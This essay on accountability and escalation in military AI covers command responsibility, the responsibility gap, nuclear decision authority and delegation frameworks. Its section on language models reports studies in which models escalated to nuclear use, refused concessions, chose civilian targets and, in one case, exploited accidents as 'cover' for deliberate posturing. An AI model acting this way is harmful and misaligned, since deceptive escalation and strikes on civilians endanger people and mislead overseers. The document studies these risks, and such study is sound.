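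Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, proposes that courts presume recklessness when commanders authorise high-risk decision-support software or fail to prevent its use, unless the commanders can show they took due care. This presumption would give commanders a strong reason to test software and document the results. But the Rome Statute protects defendants from any reversal of the burden of proof, so the ICC could not easily adopt the proposal.

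### The system acts before anyone can stop it

A missile battery in automatic mode misidentifies an airliner and fires four seconds later, before the operator can understand the display. Spadaro argues that criminal blame requires the ability to avoid the wrongful act, which this operator lacks. The superior again cannot be liable through the operator.

Investigators would have to look at the earlier decisions of the person who switched on automatic mode and the more senior person who allowed it. They probably acted reasonably if they did so during a missile attack, after closing the airspace to civilian flights, but they may have been reckless if they left the battery in automatic mode under a busy air route on a quiet day. Even then, a court that required virtual certainty of harm would probably acquit them, because most airliners would have passed safely. The developer's position depends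 partly on why the battery fired. A battery that fired in a mode meant to prevent firing has a defect, whereas one that applied the force's own overly broad criteria may have worked as ordered.

Armed forces can punish carelessness without proving a war crime. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep when her crew's negligence causes a collision with another ship. The Navy relieves her of command because she was responsible for building a crew that could work safely without her. By the same logic, a commander could lose their post over a badly supervised missile battery.

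### The responsibility gap

Philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives the classic argument that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility that no rule for assigning blame can fill. Sparrow imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. If the machine truly chooses for itself, it seems unfair to blame programmers who warned of its limitations, or a commander whose orders did not determine its choice. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

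Filler replies that commanders who delegate the execution of an attack remain responsible for it, because intent has always belonged to the people who use a weapon. Commanders are also legally expected to foresee a weapon's effects, so they are at fault if they use a system too unpredictable for that. Any gap in responsibility therefore results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice".

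This reply works well for moral responsibility and military discipline, but less well for criminal law. A weapon can be predictable enough to use responsibly and still make a rare mistake that nobody intended. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller points out that soldiers make such mistakes too, and that the law does not treat them as crimes. He thinks autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen the existing gap. Bo answers that states should not accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that human and machine errors are hard to separate when software influences people's decisions.

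A fault in shared software can also cause the same mistake in many units before anyone notices, whereas one soldier's misjudgment affects one attack. Even if machines made fewer mistakes per strike, they could cause more deaths for which nobody is criminally liable by making many more strikes possible.

### Why blame falls on the operator

Someone may still be blamed despite the gap. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the operator as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, after an accident with an automated system, the nearest person may take the blame even if they had little control, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

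After a Patriot shot down an F/A-18 in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. The recommendation fits this pattern, since the firing procedure itself was flawed. But investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown held the ship's captain responsible, so the pattern is not universal.

Filler warns that senior leaders may benefit from being able to claim they knew too little about the software, because accountability then falls mainly on lower ranks. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that focusing on whether a human is in the loop hides earlier choices and encourages policymakers to insert a person wherever one seems to be missing. If that person lacks the time or evidence to refuse a target, inserting them may mainly give investigators someone to blame.

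Blame can stop at the lower ranks even when no AI is involved. Australia's Brereton inquiry found credible information that special forces had committed war crimes in Afghanistan and recommended referring matters involving 19 individuals to the police. It found no commander above patrol level criminally responsible. O'Sullivan (2024), in *Command Responsibility in the Brereton Report*, argues that international law offers some support for such a high threshold for holding commanders criminally responsible, but that the threshold weakens their incentive to supervise their troops.

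### State responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state that violates the law of war may have to pay compensation. State responsibility therefore covers some cases that criminal law does not. For example, anyone planning an attack must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and Spadaro notes that breaching this duty is not in itself an international crime but can make the state responsible. A government could therefore owe compensation for a strike whose target its officers failed to verify, even if they all believed the target was lawful.

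Iran brought a case against the United States after the U.S.S. Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. The families did not have to prove that anyone on the Vincennes had criminal intent. *U.S.S. Vincennes (CG 49) Shootdown of Iran Air Flight #655* (McCarthy, 1991) analyses the incident.

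International courts can hear such cases only if both states have accepted their jurisdiction, and victims usually depend on their own government to bring a claim. Any payment comes from the public budget, so it may not change how the next commander behaves. According to the ICRC's *Penal repression of violations of IHL* (2026), states have a separate duty to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces and, if appropriate, prosecute the suspects.

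### A partner's recommendation and 90 seconds

Coalitions complicate this because one country's officer may approve a strike that another country's software recommended. An article on The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who receives a strike recommendation at 2:47 a.m. and has 90 seconds to decide. The model belongs to a partner nation, whose intelligence staff have studied the target for 16 hours but have never met the commander. The screen shows 94% confidence, and the Australian legal officer has 30 seconds to advise.

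The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The legal officer takes two seconds to answer. The commander also questions the partner's intelligence staff, then authorises the strike. It goes as planned, but the commander thinks about it for six months.

Australian law governs the commander's own criminal liability, whoever built the software. The Australian Government's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (1995) sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for directing an attack at civilians in a civil war, with no exception for a partner's recommendation. But the partner's rules may determine what evidence appears on the screen. If Australian rules required a second source and the partner's did not, the commander would have to ask for one or refuse the strike. With 30 of the 90 seconds reserved for legal advice, the commander would have little time to get a second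 source.

The article compares the US, British and NATO policy standards for human judgment. It says that Australia has not published its choice between them and that, in practice, Australian commanders use whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. It treats Additional Protocol I as law common to all three, but the United States has not ratified the Protocol, so the law they share is mainly customary.

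Under command responsibility, the Australian commander would not normally answer for misconduct by the partner's analysts, because they are not the commander's subordinates. The commander is still directly responsible for the decision to strike. Australia would be responsible as a state for an unlawful attack that its officer ordered, and the partner could share responsibility if it knowingly assisted. The two forces could avoid the 2:47 a.m. question by agreeing before deployment that the stricter rule applies and that either side may refuse a strike.

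### The records an investigator needs

To assign responsibility, investigators have to reconstruct what each person knew and could have done. Along with its other review checks, the Cove article proposes recording the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target, and any doubts about the training data, but investigators would need more than this in the cases above.

| Question | Useful records |
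|---|---|
| Could the approving officer have spotted the error? | What the screen showed, which evidence the officer opened and for how long |
| Were the limits reasonable? | The order setting the mode, area and duration, with its author and reasons |
| Who was on notice? | Earlier errors and warnings, with the time each person received them |
| Could anyone have stopped the attack? | Times of the recommendation, approval, launch and any attempt to abort |
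| Did the software cause the error? | Software version, input data, test results and recent updates |
| Whose rules applied? | The coalition agreement and the legal advice given at the time |

A log can record that a model gave a house a score of 94% without recording why, and a language model's written explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. Scharf and Bazzy are therefore too optimistic when they say that "black box" data give an objective account of an AI system's internal operations. Investigators would learn more if they could rerun the same version of the model on the same data, then remove one piece of evidence at a time to see what changed the result.

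Filler points out that tracing a decision is not the same as holding someone accountable for it. Somebody outside the chain of command must be able to read the records, and a commander who might be at fault should not be able to delete them. The records also need to last, because war crimes have no statute of limitations and a court might need to rerun a targeting model decades after the force stopped using it.

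## Which decisions should go up the chain because they could widen the war?

A strike can be lawful and accurate and still bring another country into a war. Decisions that could widen a war should go to someone who can weigh that risk, and in the gravest cases to the head of government. The clearest example is the use of nuclear weapons. Others include firing the first shot in a crisis and attacking an enemy's warning systems.

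### How a sound decision can widen a war

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet air defences in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. Soviet commanders on the island gave the order without permission from Moscow. They had a military reason to fire, because the aircraft was photographing sites that the United States might soon attack. But American officials could not tell whether the order had come from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. President Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier to respond to such a loss by attacking a missile site. Kennedy held back, and the two leaders reached a settlement the next day.

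An enemy attacked by an autonomous weapon would have to consider whether the software made a mistake. A 2023 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, calls unintended escalation "accidental" if nobody meant the event to happen, and "inadvertent" if a commander acted deliberately without meaning to escalate. War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, adds "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party sets two rivals against each other. A third party might do this by feeding false tracks into one side's sensors. The attack looks much the same to the victim in all these cases, and an apology may not help, because a state that had attacked on purpose could also blame its software.

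Kennedy could set aside the planned retaliation because it still needed his order. If a machine had been authorized to retaliate under the same rule, the attack could have begun before he heard that the U-2 had been shot down. Delegating a response in advance removes time that leaders could use to bargain.

Two automated forces could also react to each other before either government knows what is happening. Suppose two fleets each have software that responds to a hostile move in five seconds. If briefing a leader takes ten minutes, the fleets could make 120 moves in that time, compared with two if crews took five minutes over each move. If each response used 20% more force than the last, ten responses would multiply the force about sixfold (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2) in 50 seconds.

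Strategists call this a "flash war", and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists it among the risks that critics of military AI raise. Real fleets would not follow such a neat pattern, because missiles take time to arrive and ships run out of them. Nobody has seen a flash war, so the evidence for these dangers comes mainly from games.

### A wargame with human players

RAND, a US research organisation, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020). Human players used imagined AI and autonomous forces, and the speed of these forces led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players also showed resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems, so switching a force to automatic can be a threat even if it fires at nothing.

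RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals rivals send each other, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate. For example, a captain might see an enemy ship switching off its targeting radar as a conciliatory gesture, while software that checks only the ship's type and distance would rate the threat the same as before.

RAND describes the work as exploratory. One game can show how a crisis might go wrong, but not how likely that is. People may also be more aggressive in games than in real life, with or without autonomous weapons. In the crisis simulations for CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, most participants felt "a natural pull to escalate", although they expected little advantage from it.

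### Language models as leaders

Researchers have since replaced the human players with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the models ran eight imaginary countries and chose from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. A brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and that some games ended in nuclear use. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human feedback. These models are now long out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

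*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) is a fairer test because it compared models with 107 national security experts in the same imagined crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers presented the scenario.

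In Payne's own study, newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public announcement and an action that did not have to match it. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The rate for each model was lower, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude, because a game counted toward the 95% even if only one side used them. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. When one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

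The game also included accidents that a rival could not tell from deliberate moves. It occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one and told only that player. Such accidents occurred in 86% of games, and some models tried to exploit them. Claude reasoned that its own accident could "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident turned an already extreme choice into the most extreme one.

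In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight against the other models. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the difference may partly reflect other features of those scenarios.

Even so, given this result, a headquarters that asks a language model for advice should test whether the model recommends harsher action when the request mentions a time limit from the escalation matrix. If it does, the staff could track the limit themselves and leave it out of the request.

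### A partial replication

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, got a different result. They describe three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. In the first, the models set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided both war and demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

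League and Dawson suspect that the goals in a game cause the escalation. Other researchers blame models' training texts, which contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson say they cannot settle the question because they ran each version only a few times and their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and the free choice of moves. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying these two factors separately.

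If they are right about goals, the wording of a request could change the advice a commander gets. "How do we force them off the island?" sets a goal much like Red's in the third version, while "How do we end this without losing the island?" leaves more room for compromise. Staff could ask both questions and show the commander both answers.

### What the games can show

Simulated games are good at exposing a model's weaknesses. Researchers can change one sentence, run the crisis again and see whether the model becomes more aggressive. Before a headquarters relies on a new model, they can also compare it with the one it would replace.

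The games cannot show how likely a real command is to start a nuclear war. Payne's models made every decision themselves, whereas a real leader has advisers, allies and officers who may object. His scenarios also pushed the models towards action. One included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again, and every game produced a winner. Researchers also cannot check the results against reality, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war.

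Running more games with the same model does not solve this, because every run has the same bias, as League and Dawson point out. A model may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In their games about the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier.

### Could automation calm a crisis?

Automation may help contain a crisis, because software does not get frightened or tired, and a frightened crew may fire at a friendly or civilian aircraft. This is a good reason to give crews better tools to identify what they see. The argument is weaker when applied to political leaders, because fear can also restrain people. Payne suggests that fear of nuclear war influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack this restraint because they reason about such a war only in the abstract.

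Uncrewed forces can also make a loss easier to accept. After Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said it would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. A pilot's death could have made that decision much harder. But for the same reason, an enemy may be more willing to shoot at a drone. RAND's wargame suggested that crewed forces may be better at deterring an attack.

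Automation is easiest to justify for defence against incoming weapons. If a ship's automatic defences stop a missile, its government can take a day to decide how to respond, whereas the loss of 200 sailors would put it under pressure to retaliate within hours. Intercepting a missile usually harms nobody on the other side, so it gives the enemy less reason to escalate than attacking the launcher would. A commander could therefore delegate interception to the automatic system and still refer any attack on the launcher up the chain.

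### Who decides on nuclear weapons?

The major nuclear powers appear to agree that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over that decision, but their statement was a political commitment with no way to verify compliance. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. A later administration can replace that policy without Congress's approval.

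The Senate committee's 2026 defence bill would put a narrower rule into law, banning AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023. It is unconfirmed whether the negotiated text from the Senate Armed Services Committee includes the ban.

The word "detonation" matters because some nuclear weapons could operate alone for days after a person launches them. In 2018, RAND described Status-6, a Russian underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the US coast at perhaps 100 km per hour. Communicating under water is difficult, so the drone would need some autonomy to evade defences. At that speed, a journey of 6,000 km would take 60 hours. If the two governments agreed to a ceasefire on the second day, Russia might be unable to recall the drone. A US law would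 not bind Russia, but any agreement between nuclear powers should cover what a weapon does after launch.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill that would ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the Senate committee did not adopt the ban. Software could therefore rank targets or prepare the options a president sees. RAND pointed out that an AI with no connection to the launchers could still advise leaders on escalation. Its list of options might leave out a smaller response or the choice to wait.

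### Would AI give leaders more time?

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that using AI in nuclear early warning would give leaders more time. Supporters hope it will make fewer mistakes and detect launches sooner, which would be valuable even if it gained only a few minutes, because a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target. But even very accurate software can make a rare mistake, including one that no person would make, and officers may not be able to see why it raised the alarm. They would have to check the warning before anyone acted on it. If the software saved four minutes and the extra checks took six, the president would have two minutes less.

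Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose software checks for launches once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and gives a false alarm once in a million checks. It would raise a false alarm about every two years, whereas nuclear powers have gone decades without a nuclear attack.

Requiring a second type of sensor to confirm a reported attack would help, provided the same software does not interpret the data from both. AI could still help find evidence that contradicts a warning, such as a known space launch at the same site. But officers should not treat the absence of such evidence as confirmation of an attack.

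### Other decisions to reserve

A decision should go up the chain if the officer on the spot can't see its main consequences. It should go to the lowest authority that knows about any talks with the enemy and can weigh the effect on the wider war. That could be a regional commander for a minor incident, or the head of government for an attack that would start a war. Five acts besides nuclear use meet this test.

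| Act | Reason to reserve it | What can stay at a lower level |
|---|---|---|
| First fire in a crisis | The enemy may take one crew's shot as a government's decision to go to war | Intercepting an incoming weapon |
| Strikes on command or warning systems | The enemy may fear a nuclear attack, or lose the means to order a ceasefire | Tracking them and preparing options |
| Strikes across a border | They can bring another state into the war | Following the target with sensors outside that state's territory |
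| Attacks on satellites | A satellite may serve nuclear forces or neutral countries | Moving or shielding one's own satellites |
| Switching a force to automatic fire during a crisis | The enemy may see it as a threat, and leaders lose the pause before each shot | Automatic defence against incoming weapons, within limits set beforehand |

Strikes on command and warning systems need particular care because one radar or headquarters may serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A targeting officer may see only a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. If it also warns of nuclear attack, the enemy's leaders could interpret a strike on it as an attempt to blind them before a nuclear first strike. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) revisits Cold War thinking about how such unintended steps could lead to nuclear war. Targeting software should therefore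 mark these sites as reserved for higher command, even if they rank highly as conventional targets.

Who approves an attack on a satellite should also depend on the method. An operator can stop jamming a satellite if the other government objects, but destroying one is permanent and can leave debris that threatens other countries' spacecraft. Political leaders might let a regional commander approve brief jamming of a purely military communications satellite but reserve the decision on any physical attack for themselves. They should make both decisions if the satellite provides nuclear warning, because even brief jamming could cause alarm.

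Weapons that pursue moving targets may follow them across borders. Suppose an autonomous drone is following a missile launcher that drives into a neutral country. The crew may still think destroying the launcher is a good decision, especially if it has just fired, but the neutral government could respond to the strike by closing its airspace or joining the enemy. The drone should have to break off at the border unless a higher authority has already approved the pursuit.

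If a crew refers a decision upward, the target may escape while they wait. Suppose waiting for approval adds a 10% chance of losing the target, while striking without approval carries a 1% chance of widening the war. If referral removed the risk of a wider war entirely, it would be worthwhile as long as a wider war was more than ten times as bad as losing the target. If it removed only half the risk, a wider war would have to be more than twenty times as bad. An attack on a warning radar would easily meet either threshold, but a shot at a surveillance drone over the force's own territory might not.

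Leaders can reduce the delay by approving some of these acts in advance, as US commanders may already do for crossing a border once hostilities begin. Such an approval should end when its conditions no longer hold.

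## Which decisions should be left to the machine?

Most combat decisions are unlikely to widen a war, so they can stay below the head of government. Armed forces still have to choose whether a person or a machine makes them. There are four main positions: a person approves every attack; a person sets limits and the machine acts within them; the machine acts unless a person stops it; or the law bans some uses. A force can combine them, for example by letting a ship's defences fire on missiles automatically while an officer approves every strike on land.

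### A person approves every attack

President Trump told Time magazine in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). "I wouldn't allow AI to do it," he said. But US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack.

Approval just before an attack lets someone act on facts that planners could not have known, such as a bus stopping beside the target. It also means that an identifiable person had the chance to refuse.

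Human approval may be impossible or may add little. If 50 drones attack a base at once and an officer spends 20 seconds on each, reviewing them all takes more than 16 minutes. An officer cannot approve anything if the enemy has jammed the link. Even with a working link, people often accept bad advice if they have no independent evidence to check it against.

### A person sets the limits

In the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) argues that debates about autonomous weapons pay too much attention to the last moments of a strike. By then, people have designed the weapon, chosen its mission and decided where and when to use it. Deveraux quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who considers human judgment sufficient if the attack follows from "a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack".

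Planners may have hours to study an area, while an operator watching a screen may have seconds. One precedent is the Mark 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that rested on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at any it detected. Its designers made it ignore surface ships. In 2018 the United States told the UN talks that an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex would resemble artillery fired at the same ground.

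But limits set in advance can become outdated, and the danger grows with the size of the search. The US military successfully tested LOCAAS, a small flying munition that searched for its own targets. Work says the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared it would attack the wrong things, especially over larger areas or longer missions. Increasing a weapon's search radius from 2 to 10 km makes the area 25 times as large, so if civilian vehicles are evenly spread, the weapon must distinguish 25 times as many of them from its targets.

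### The machine acts unless a person stops it

Navies already use this arrangement for missile defence. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, compares it to a centaur, with a human head directing an animal body. The machine provides speed and precision, and the person can notice situations that the machine's designers did not foresee.

Human supervision only works if the person has time to understand what is happening. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that this kind of supervision "collapses under realistic operational conditions" and becomes rubber-stamping. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke suggest that the minotaur, which has an animal's head on a human body, is a better comparison than the centaur because the AI leads and people follow. US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a centaur team than in a minotaur team, according to a study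 by Lushenko and Sparrow. But a crew that never has time to object may be in a minotaur team even if it believes it is in a centaur team.

### The law bans some uses

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has sought a ban on weapons that would decide "who lives and dies" without further human intervention, as Stumborg, Roh and Rosen note in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (2021). The 98 states that support a binding agreement, or are open to negotiating one, may not all want a ban that broad.

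The case for a ban is strongest for weapons that target people. The philosopher Leonard Kahn, quoted by Deveraux, says there is "no algorithm for determining whether someone is a combatant". A fighter may be wounded or trying to surrender, and Sparrow adds that whether someone is a legitimate target often depends on the political context. A ban would also protect civilians from a commander who sets poor limits under pressure.

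Deveraux replies that software could learn to recognise signs such as an enemy uniform, a weapon and a position in enemy-held territory. A wounded soldier could show the same signs, though Deveraux expects the technology to improve. A more serious objection is that a ban would be hard to verify. A drone that needs approval today could attack by itself after a software update, and it would look the same to an inspector.

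Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons could be ethical in roles where the question of surrender seldom arises. That supports banning only autonomous attacks on people, which would still allow machines to intercept missiles.

### Hegseth and Bradley

In 2026, two senior US defence leaders emphasised different conditions for using AI in combat. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars" and wanted systems without "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". In remarks reported in May, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said troops had to be "very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* quotes both men.

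Bradley could imagine AI determining which targets to hit and did not insist on human approval for every attack, but he said people must first be confident that it will use violence only where they intend. Hegseth requires the use to be lawful, while Bradley also wants evidence that the system works as intended. A new drone could be lawful to use in some settings but have too short a record to satisfy Bradley.

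The two were not debating each other. Hegseth was mainly objecting to limits imposed by AI companies, a separate issue from how much a commander should delegate. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expects autonomous weapons to be a "key and essential part" of US warfare, according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026). Small Wars Journal reports that Senator Ruben Gallego has asked Hegseth to explain how the updated weapons directive would prevent harm to US personnel.

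### Six tests for delegating a decision

A force can decide how much authority to give the machine for each kind of decision, rather than adopt one position for every weapon. It can consider the time available, whether anyone can reverse the decision, the type of target, the civilians nearby, the machine's reliability in that environment, and what happens if communications fail.

Lack of time is the usual reason to delegate a decision to a machine, but it is a good reason only when the situation itself leaves too little time, as when a missile is in flight. Amoroso and colleagues call this *inherent* scarcity of time and distinguish it from scarcity *induced* by making people keep pace with software. They cite Israeli sources who said that software had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

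Reversible decisions are safer to delegate. A mission usually includes both reversible and irreversible decisions, so a commander could let a drone search for a vehicle and follow it, but require approval to attack. Deveraux imagines a "minefield" of circling drones that operators could switch off to let neutral traffic pass, whereas ordinary landmines can stay dangerous long after a war.

The type of target affects both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it does. An incoming missile has nobody on board. A tank has a crew, but its shape is distinctive, while a person's status can change in a second. Deveraux suggests that policy could forbid autonomous attacks on people and on wheeled military vehicles, which resemble civilian ones. A stricter policy would allow attacks only on easily recognised targets, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles. Deveraux thinks this would make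 the weapons much less useful. Even the stricter policy needs care, because excavators and bulldozers often have tracks too.

Protecting nearby civilians is a separate problem from identifying the target. A weapon can correctly recognise a tank and still kill a family in the house next to it. Software trained to find tanks may have no way to estimate how many people are in nearby buildings.

Evidence of reliability has to come from testing, and rare errors take many tests to rule out. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, its true error rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). A perfect record in 300 tests is therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without an error. The test conditions also have to resemble those where the weapon will operate, since 3,000 successes in a desert are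 weak evidence of how it will perform in a snowy forest.

When communications are lost, autonomy becomes more useful because nobody can approve an attack, but also more dangerous because nobody can stop one. Lost communications and a shortage of time are both reasons a commander might want a machine to decide, but neither is evidence that it can decide well. A weapon that is unreliable around civilians is no more reliable when there are only five seconds to decide. The commander may have to move the battery or close the airspace instead.

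### Before launch or at the moment of attack?

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, a two-part article from the US National Defense University, divide autonomy into five levels.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Main risk | What people need to provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Finds patterns and makes recommendations | Decide directly | Overconfidence in the data | Active checking of outputs |
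| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts results | Decide, with structured reliance on AI | Too narrow a choice of options | Questions about assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Watch and intervene | Passive monitoring | Fixed points for intervention and review |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within a defined mission | Design and authorise it beforehand | Unclear responsibility | Built-in ethical limits and accountability |
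| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | Oversee strategy | Conflict escalation and loss of clear command | Testing before use and limits in doctrine |

As autonomy increases, human judgment moves from the attack itself to the design of the system and its mission. Annett and Giordano see a danger in this because nobody deliberates at the moment of action. They want mandatory human checkpoints at "escalation thresholds", outputs that people can understand, and logs that investigators can audit. Commanders would adjust the level of autonomy to the mission and involve humans more where the risk is higher. The article does not define the thresholds or explain what a system should do at a checkpoint when it cannot reach anyone.

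Deveraux is more comfortable with judgment that comes before launch, provided policy spells out what it involves. The proposal covers certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Operators would train and qualify on the weapon. Division or joint task force commanders would have authority to release weapons sent deep into enemy territory, and brigade or even battalion commanders could release less controversial ones. Staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. After a mistaken attack, units would investigate and add the incident to a shared database, much as the military does for aviation accidents.

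This is more practical than the word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive. But Deveraux also claims that a human is always in the loop, because people design and launch every weapon. That is as true of a landmine left beside a school as of a carefully planned strike, so the protection has to come from the restrictions, and Deveraux leaves most of those to commanders.

The checklist could draw on work by Stumborg and colleagues at CNA, a US research organisation. They collected 565 possible sources of risk from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and wrote each as a question. They sorted these into 13 groups: shared terminology, legal accountability, the degree of autonomy, the need for autonomy, command and control, protected people and objects, records made before operations, records made during them, human-machine teaming, testing, training, mission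 duration and area, and civil rights.

Engineers could turn the 565 questions into contract requirements, and commanders could use them before a mission. A crew could not work through them all during an attack, so staff would need to select the relevant ones beforehand. The list also gives no general rule for weighing a good answer about training against a bad answer about civilians.

### The wounded soldier

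In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would give machines more freedom than Deveraux would. Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a system of instructions given in advance. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, with the machine as the subordinate.

They illustrate this with a fictional story. An uncrewed vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital because enemy missiles make a helicopter rescue too dangerous. The vehicle offers three routes to the commander, who chooses the one that balances speed and concealment. The commander tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5% to the journey.

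A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it is in a communications dead zone. It takes the detour without waiting for an answer, and the commander approves the decision afterwards. On a one-hour journey, the vehicle would have exceeded the limit by 72 seconds.

The story is an easy case for initiative because the detour serves the passenger and threatens nobody else, and few people would want the vehicle to stop and let the soldier die. An armed drone that exceeded a limit could attack someone the commander never considered, and approval afterwards would not help the victim. Hepworth and colleagues do want ethical and legal constraints on machines, but their story does not address how a machine should act when those constraints conflict with the mission.

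### Human control over advice

Amoroso and colleagues extend the idea of meaningful human control to decision-support systems. They argue that people must be able to check the software's conclusions, carefully judge its recommendations, predict the effects of acting on them, and reject them. An officer who can reject a recommendation but has no time to check it does not meet that standard.

Amoroso and colleagues see three roles for people: catching the machine's failures, taking responsibility, and acting as moral agents. Incentives can undermine the first role, because an officer who wrongly overrides the software may be blamed personally, while one who follows it can blame the machine. Amoroso and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, clearly assigned responsibilities, and training that encourages scepticism. They would prefer a treaty requiring these measures,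 with national doctrine as second best.

The slower interfaces would suit decisions where the scarcity of time is induced, but not those where it is inherent.

### How well do language models follow the law of war?

A commander might also want software that can judge whether an attack is lawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 30 simulated conflicts each, with one model playing all six countries in a simulation. On each of 14 turns, a country could choose three actions from a list of 30, including strikes on military bases, dual-use sites such as bridges, and civilian sites such as hospitals.

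LLaMA-3.1 selected at least one civilian target in 20 of its 30 simulations and averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation. GPT-4o did so in about a third of its simulations, averaging 1.5 strikes, and Gemini-2.5 in five, averaging 0.9. These strikes were a small share of up to 252 actions, but even one deliberate strike on a hospital or refugee camp is a grave error.

The models also chose more harmful targets as the conflicts went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty value based on three past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average value for strikes on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall intends the values for comparing models, not for predicting casualties. The game offered unlawful targets as ordinary options and had no human reviewers, so it does not show how often a real headquarters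 would attack a hospital.

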